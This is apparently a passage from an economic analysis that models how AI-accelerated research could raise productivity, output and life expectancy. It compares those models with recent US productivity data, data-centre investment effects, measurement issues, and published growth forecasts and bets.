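With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − s). If the people and equipment that used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones and are equally productive there, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), and the ceiling with σ = 0.5 rises to 1/(1 − s)².

Software is about 2% of US GDP. In Charles Jones's example, infinite software would therefore raise GDP by about 2%, or by about 4% if programmers and their computers moved to other work.

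| Tasks that improve without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, other inputs stay put | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Software, inputs move | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Cognitive work worth a third of GDP, other inputs stay put | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| The same work, inputs move | 78% | 125% | 406% |

The 19% is the gain from automating half of labour, which earns two-thirds of GDP. Conversable Economist (2026) mistakenly describes it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, which would raise GDP by 35% on the same assumptions.

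The software ceiling covers only what software does now. Unlimited programming would also produce software for tasks that people currently do, such as processing insurance claims, and the cost of those tasks would count towards s. If those tasks were worth another 10% of GDP, s would be 12%, and the ceiling with σ = 0.5 would rise to 14% if other inputs stayed where they are, or 29% if they moved.

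If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, and economists have not ruled that out. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they note that published estimates fall both above and below 1.

### Three speed-ups from start to finish

The calculation below is this report's own, and its round-number assumptions are illustrations, not measurements. It follows three research speed-ups through to national output:

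- **η = 2** is about what computer scientists would gain from fully adopting today's AI, before counting equipment costs.
- **η = 4** is what a field would gain if AI did all of its human work at a sixteenth of the cost, while equipment still took a third of the original budget.
- **η = 15** is what fields with little physical work would gain if AI did all non-physical tasks and equipment cost nothing.

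Each speed-up takes full effect immediately and then stays constant. Without AI, TFP grows by 1% a year, and β is 3. The first row of the table comes from the path formula for a one-off speed-up, and each later row adds one adjustment to the row above.

| | η = 2, after 10 years | η = 2, eventually | η = 4, after 10 years | η = 4, eventually | η = 15, after 10 years | η = 15, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
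| TFP, no adjustments | 8% | 26% | 21% | 59% | 67% | 147% |
| Three years from research to use | 6% | 26% | 16% | 59% | 54% | 147% |
| Research causes half of TFP growth | 3% | 14% | 9% | 36% | 32% | 100% |
| Half the economy benefits | 1.5% | 7% | 4% | 16% | 15% | 37% |
| Output, after capital adjusts | 1.6% | 10% | 4.6% | 25% | 16% | 61% |

A three-year lag may be too short. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines. With a thirty-year lag, every ten-year figure in the table would be zero.

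The next row covers the case where only half of TFP growth comes from research that AI can speed up. Charles Jones attributes about three-quarters of TFP growth to ideas. If two-thirds of that portion comes from formal research, then formal research accounts for half of TFP growth. An η of 4 then makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast.

In the sector row, we assume that the faster fields of research serve industries that make up half the economy, and that the other half gains nothing. We set σ to 0.5 and allow workers and capital to move between the two halves. The last row adds the slow build-up of capital that follows a rise in TFP.

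With η = 15, output is 16% higher after ten years, which raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. With η = 4, annual growth rises by just under half a point, and with η = 2 it rises by less than 0.2 points.

These gains are separate from those of using AI to produce goods and services. Aghion and Bunel estimate that this direct use raises TFP by 6.8%, which is more than the 4% that research adds in ten years with η = 4. If the direct gain then stayed at 6.8%, the gain from research would exceed it in about year 16. With η = 15, the gain from research would already be larger in year ten. Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, argues that research may be where AI has its most important economic effect. This seems more likely over thirty years than over ten.

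### Adding health

Medicines have recently added about 0.05 years to American life expectancy each year. Suppose AI speeds up medical research by the same three multiples, trials and review still take eight years, and medical progress gets harder at the same rate as technology in general. Only the first two years of faster research would then reach patients within the decade. With η = 4, those two years would produce about 5.4 extra years' worth of ordinary progress, which would add about 0.3 years to life expectancy.

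The table uses the full-income rule to convert the extra years of life expectancy into consumption, with each year worth about 6% of consumption. Consumption is assumed to rise in line with output.

| | η = 2 | η = 4 | η = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 10 years** | | | |
| Output | 1.6% | 4.6% | 16% |
| Years of life gained | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Value of those years | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Full income | 2% | 6% | 23% |
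| **After 30 years** | | | |
| Output | 5% | 13% | 38% |
| Years of life gained | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Value of those years | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Full income | 10% | 24% | 71% |

Health adds much less than output in the first decade because few of the new medicines have arrived. By year thirty, the two gains are similar in size when η is 2 or 4.

The health figures for η = 15 are hard to believe. Much of biology is physical work, so AI would also have to automate the laboratory to reach that speed. Trials would have to change too, because on today's trial budgets approvals could rise at most about 3.5-fold, even if every drug tested succeeded. A more plausible combination is a speed-up of 15 in the research behind ordinary industries and 2 in medicine, which would raise full income by about 44% after thirty years.

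On the other hand, the health figures include only medicines that work much like existing ones. A treatment that slowed ageing by a tenth would add about four years to the lives of people who took it from age 30, more than the gain in any column of the table.

### Counting each gain once

Several of these steps could count the same gain, or the same obstacle, twice:

- **Bottlenecks.** Benjamin Jones's "double bottleneck" justifies the sector adjustment only if η describes the fields that serve part of the economy. If η is already an average for all research, including fields that AI does not speed up, the adjustment would count the slow fields twice.
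- **Historical comparisons.** Aghion and Bunel's figures of 0.8 and 1.3 points a year come from total productivity growth, so they include whatever computers and electricity did for research. It is reasonable to add a research gain to their 6.8% estimate, but not to these.
- **Health care.** If the half of the economy that benefits includes drug companies and hospitals, better treatments could count as extra output and again as extra years of life. It is simplest to leave medical research out of the output calculation.
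- **Longer working lives.** Any extra output from later retirement belongs in the output line, where this calculation sets it at zero.

The output and health lines can also compete for resources. If trials expand fourfold, the extra money and staff must come from other uses, and neither line includes a deduction for this.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the η = 4 case, in which output is 4.6% higher after ten years and eventually 25% higher. Each row changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. The last column shows how each assumption could affect the upper bound.

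| Assumption | Values tried | Output after 10 years | Output eventually | Effect on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up, η | 2 to 15 | 1.6% to 16% | 10% to 61% | Removes it in the sectors that benefit, if η has no limit |
| Share of the economy that benefits | A quarter to all | 2.3% to 9.5% | 11% to 58% | Extends an unlimited gain to the whole economy, at 100% |
| Share of TFP growth from research | A quarter to all | 2.4% to 8.4% | 15% to 39% | None |
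| Lag from research to use | Seven years to none | 2.1% to 6.2% | 25% | None |
| Arrival of the speed-up | Over ten years, or overnight | 1.7% to 4.6% | 25% | None |
| Fishing-out parameter, β | 5 to 1 | 4.0% to 5.3% | 14% to 84% | Removes it in the sectors that benefit, at zero |
| σ between sectors | 0.3 to 1 | 4.6% | 24% to 26% | Extends an unlimited gain to the whole economy, at 1 or more |
| Feedback from technology to research | None | 4.6% | 25% | Removes it in the sectors that benefit, if strong enough |

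Over ten years, η matters most by a wide margin, followed by how much of the economy benefits. β hardly matters in that time, but it has the largest effect on the long-run result. Measuring η in more fields would therefore improve a ten-year forecast more than refining β would.

No single row removes the upper bound for the whole economy. Removing it requires both that technology can improve without limit somewhere and that the rest of the economy doesn't hold back the overall gain. If research became infinitely fast for half the economy and did nothing for the other half, TFP could at most quadruple with σ = 0.5, even if workers and capital moved freely. Investment could eventually turn that into an eightfold rise in output. Calculating this ceiling doesn't require estimates of η or β, but the result depends heavily on σ. TFP could rise at most 2.7-fold with σ = 0.3 and 16-fold with σ =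 0.75.

For a lower bound, suppose every field stayed at η = 1.25, roughly what current AI could do for a chemistry laboratory. The same steps would then give 0.4% more output after ten years and about 3% eventually. This assumes AI stops improving today, which is very pessimistic. But it also assumes that the extra findings are as good as the old ones and that funders don't cut research budgets because research has become cheaper, when a cut of one fifth would eliminate the gain.

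### How close the feedback is to removing the bound

Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of the feedback into a single number, Φ. Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Φ is 0.95 when they set their model's parameters from the history of US private business, and 2.06 when they use the computer industry's rate of improvement.

A Φ of 0.95 is closer to an explosion than the slow growth in their main results suggests. With the population growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, although getting there would take a very long time. They also give an approximate formula:

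Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With their historical x of 1.7% and σ of 0.3, Φ comes out just below 1. It would pass 1 if x were 1.75%, or if σ were slightly higher. With σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, Φ would be 1.3. Nobody can measure x or σ precisely enough to tell which side of 1 the economy is on.

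This uncertainty has little effect on a ten-year forecast. In the simplest version of the model, with Φ at 1.3 and growth starting at 2%, growth becomes infinite only after 167 years. Even with Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2%, this takes 23 years, and closer to 40 in the full model. An economy can therefore look ordinary for decades even if it has no long-run upper bound. The exception would be a much faster feedback loop that starts in AI software, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

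Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones presented in May. They differ largely because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. If all of the 30% growth came from TFP and the whole economy benefited, then with β = 3, research effort would have to be 30 times its normal level on the first day and 240 times by the time TFP had doubled. A one-off 15-fold speed-up of research could not produce such growth even for a day, so the forecast depends on AI research effort that keeps multiplying, or on robots and software that take over production directly.

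## Comparing the forecasts with economic data so far

Output per hour in US businesses has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, see little sign that AI is the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) compiled figures on data centre investment, AI companies' revenue, adoption and prices. For jobs and productivity, they reviewed existing studies instead of making a new estimate. They conclude, from analysis done mostly in June 2026, that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

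The effect is small partly because most people still use AI lightly. More than 40% of American workers use it at work, but only about 10% use it every day, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (智通财经, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the paper. If AI made the daily users 10% more productive and helped nobody else, output per hour would rise by 1%, or about 0.3% for each year since ChatGPT's launch. Companies also use AI relatively little in R&D, so faster research can't explain much of the pickup.

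*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and also found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Measured gains were smaller than executives thought.

The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about the national figures. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest that if AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries most exposed to it, such as finance and information. Productivity does seem to grow faster in those industries, but Soto and colleagues found no clear change in the pattern over time.

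### The latest productivity figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the full year it rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth is therefore close to its long-run average after an unusually slow decade. ChatGPT was released almost halfway through the period since the end of 2019.

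The figures also change as better data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the quarterly rate at 3.6%, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower figure for the year. That 0.3-point revision is larger than the yearly effect of doubling research speed, which added less than 0.2 points to growth in the calculation with η = 2.

National productivity data will be almost useless for detecting a moderate research speed-up within a decade, because growth varies too much from year to year. Suppose yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around its average, the old growth rate is known, and a change counts as detected when it exceeds twice the standard error. If faster research added 1.5 points to growth, as in the η = 15 case, economists would need about four years of data to detect it. They would need about 36 years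 if it added 0.5 points, roughly the η = 4 case, and more than 200 if it added 0.2 points.

### What building data centres adds to GDP

Building a data centre raises GDP as soon as companies spend the money, whether or not anyone makes good use of the computers. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the size of this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

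Imports account for most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which don't count towards US GDP, and thinks the true share could be higher. Carollo and colleagues put the share at about half. With their figure, the direct addition would be about 0.65% of GDP, before accounting for any rise in interest rates.

The rise in AI companies' share prices has also made households richer, so they spend more. Together, data centre construction and the stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6%. But the economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

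None of these estimates includes higher productivity from AI. Furman believes a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Using his model, he estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year if the building boom and the stock market gains ended. Such a slowdown would not show whether AI was making laboratories more productive.

### Separating construction, everyday use and research

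An example shows how the three effects differ. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on a data centre, including $15 billion on imported equipment. GDP rises by the remaining $5 billion that year. A year later, an insurer rents some of the computers and settles the same number of claims in fewer hours. A laboratory rents others to design a better battery. Eight years later, delivery vans with that battery make more trips a day.

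The construction appears in investment data and stops adding to GDP growth when spending stops rising. The insurer's gain appears as higher output per hour in an industry that uses AI. The battery raises productivity at a delivery company that may not use AI. The comparison that Soto and colleagues suggest could detect the insurer's gain but not the battery's. The battery's gain could even look like evidence against the claim that AI raises productivity, because it would occur in an industry with little exposure to AI.

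TFP helps separate construction from the other two because it subtracts the contribution of additional equipment. But Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may credit some of AI's gains to equipment when they belong in TFP, or the reverse.

The battery comes last because the laboratory has to finish the research, a manufacturer has to develop the product, and delivery companies have to replace their vans. Electricity took even longer to spread. Rinehart (2026) notes in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but that it did not overtake steam until around 1920 and the switch was not complete until the 1940s.

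### Earlier signs of faster research

Other data should change before TFP does. The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Sign | When to expect a change | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings that hold up | 1 to 3 years | AI makes weak papers cheaper to write |
| Patents | 2 to 5 years | AI makes applications cheaper to write |
| New products and their sales | 1 to 10 years, earliest in software | Companies release more products that few people use |
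| Drugs entering Phase 1 | 2 to 5 years | Companies test more candidates of the same quality |
| Phase 2 success rates | 5 years or more | Companies choose easier targets |

A rise in patents would normally be encouraging, because Fort and colleagues found a stable link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth. But AI could break that link by helping firms patent minor ideas, so a rise in patents would be more convincing if the firms' sales per worker also rose.

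For health, the best early sign would be a higher Phase 2 success rate, because failures at that stage waste so much of the trial budget. Detecting a rise from 28% to 40% would take results from about 115 drugs, but the best-known count of drugs found with AI included ten.

### Gains that GDP can miss

Real GDP is total spending adjusted for prices, so errors in measuring prices become errors in measuring output. Suppose a law firm uses AI to halve its price for a contract and writes as many contracts as before. Its revenue falls by half. If statisticians record the price cut correctly, real output stays the same and productivity rises, because the lawyers work fewer hours. If they miss it, the firm appears to produce half as much. Soto and colleagues say this is a particular problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

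A free AI tutor adds nothing directly to GDP, and it lowers GDP if families stop paying a human tutor and save the money. Statisticians also largely miss what people gain when a new product first becomes available, because it has no price from the previous year to compare with.

Spending can also move between industries. If cheaper insurance saves a family $500 and they spend it in restaurants, GDP includes the meals, but the growth appears in industry data under restaurants, not insurance. This makes it harder to trace the gain back to AI.

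Companies' preparations for AI can hide its gains for a while. 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, expects a "J-curve", in which companies pay to reorganise before they benefit. Suppose 5% of a firm's staff spend a year preparing its data for AI. If statisticians count these employees' pay as an ordinary cost rather than an investment, measured productivity falls by 5% that year. When the benefits arrive, measured productivity growth overstates the true growth.

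All these problems existed before AI. If GDP had always understated annual growth by half a point, economists could still compare growth between decades. Measurement errors can hide a speed-up only if they have become larger.

### Whether powerful technologies disappear from GDP

An opinion article in Gulf Times goes further and argues that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from measured GDP. When a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and so does its contribution to GDP. Telecoms kept about the same share of GDP even as phones became thousands of times more powerful. The article also suggests that companies will waste much of AI's power competing with each other, as when both sides in a lawsuit get better research tools and neither gains an advantage.

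But the gain remains even when a product's share of spending shrinks. Suppose a product takes 4% of spending, its price falls by 99%, and σ is 0.5. Its share drops to about 0.4%, but real income still rises by 7.6% because people can buy more of everything with the money they save. A correct price index would record that rise, and real GDP would stay higher permanently. Further improvements to the product would add little, which is the bottleneck problem again.

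Gulf Times imagines a cheap drug that gives everyone 100 years of perfect health, and predicts that it would add almost nothing to GDP. That is roughly right for the drug's sales, but GDP might rise a great deal because healthy people could work longer and many hospital staff could move to other work.

The article says no digital technology since the 1960s has measurably affected medium-term growth. But according to Aghion and Bunel's figures, US productivity growth was 0.8 percentage points a year higher during the computer boom. The boom faded, so the article's doubts about lasting growth are easier to defend.

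### What forecasters expect

Official forecasts show little change in growth. 赵 cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast of 1.7% a year in the long run, and gives the most optimistic Federal Reserve forecast as about 2.4%. Gad Levanon expects 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

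Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. The table shows what various growth rates would mean if they lasted for 15 years, though most of the forecasters do not claim that they would.

| Forecaster | Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
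| Congressional Budget Office | 1.7% | 1.3 times |
| Levanon | 3% to 4% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | 4 to 8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |
| Douglas | 100% | 33,000 times |

McCrory estimates that today's AI, used as it is now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over a decade. He bases this on the time Claude users save on their tasks. Furman objected that tasks AI can't automate may limit the overall gain.

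Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in conditions like a technological singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). GDP is now about $34 trillion, so it would have to grow just under 7% a year. If his figure includes inflation of 2.5%, real growth would be a little over 4%, which Moll and Imas would consider reasonable.

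The same report describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which roughly four-fifths of every group surveyed thought the world at the end of 2030 would not be very different from today's. This is weak evidence about growth. Four years of 4% growth would make the economy 17% larger, compared with 8% at 2% growth, and many people might still say that the world looked much the same.

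AI insiders and economists have continued to disagree widely even when they had an incentive to find common ground. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and someone who started at 30% should move to 56%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they now disagree more than before. Another explanation, from Moll and Imas, is that people in AI companies may assume the rest of the economy will change as fast as their own workplaces.

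### A bet on growth of 15%

Moll has also bet on his view. He wins if US real GDP per person doesn't grow by at least 15% within any single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms agreed in August. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000. On the other side, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 between them. (In November, EconoTimes named other participants and gave a larger stake for Moll, at the same odds.)

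The bet counts only growth above the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession can't easily decide it. If GDP per person fell by 10% and then rose by 17%, it would be only about 5% above the peak.

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Someone who put the chance at 25% would bet on fast growth even though they thought they would probably lose. The odds don't reveal anyone's exact forecast, partly because money would be worth less to the winners if everyone had suddenly become much richer.

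If Moll wins, AI may still have transformed the economy. Income per person could have grown by 10% a year for seven years, almost doubling. Research could have become 15 times as fast without growth coming close to 15%. Official GDP would also leave out most of the value of any health gains.

If Moll loses, the economy will have changed enormously, but that won't show that faster research caused the change. Machines taking over production would be a more likely cause. A single year of 15% growth also wouldn't show that growth had become permanently faster, because it could jump while companies installed robots and then return to its old rate.

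Another bet is designed to avoid the measurement problem by having one of the bettors, Caplan, judge what output really was, whatever the official figures are. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if real world output in any year by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Output would have to grow 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky would also win if a catastrophe halved output, so his winning wouldn't necessarily mean that people had become richer. But 2044 is a better date than 2033 for judging the effects of faster research, because many technologies that laboratories start work on now will not be in wide use by 2033.
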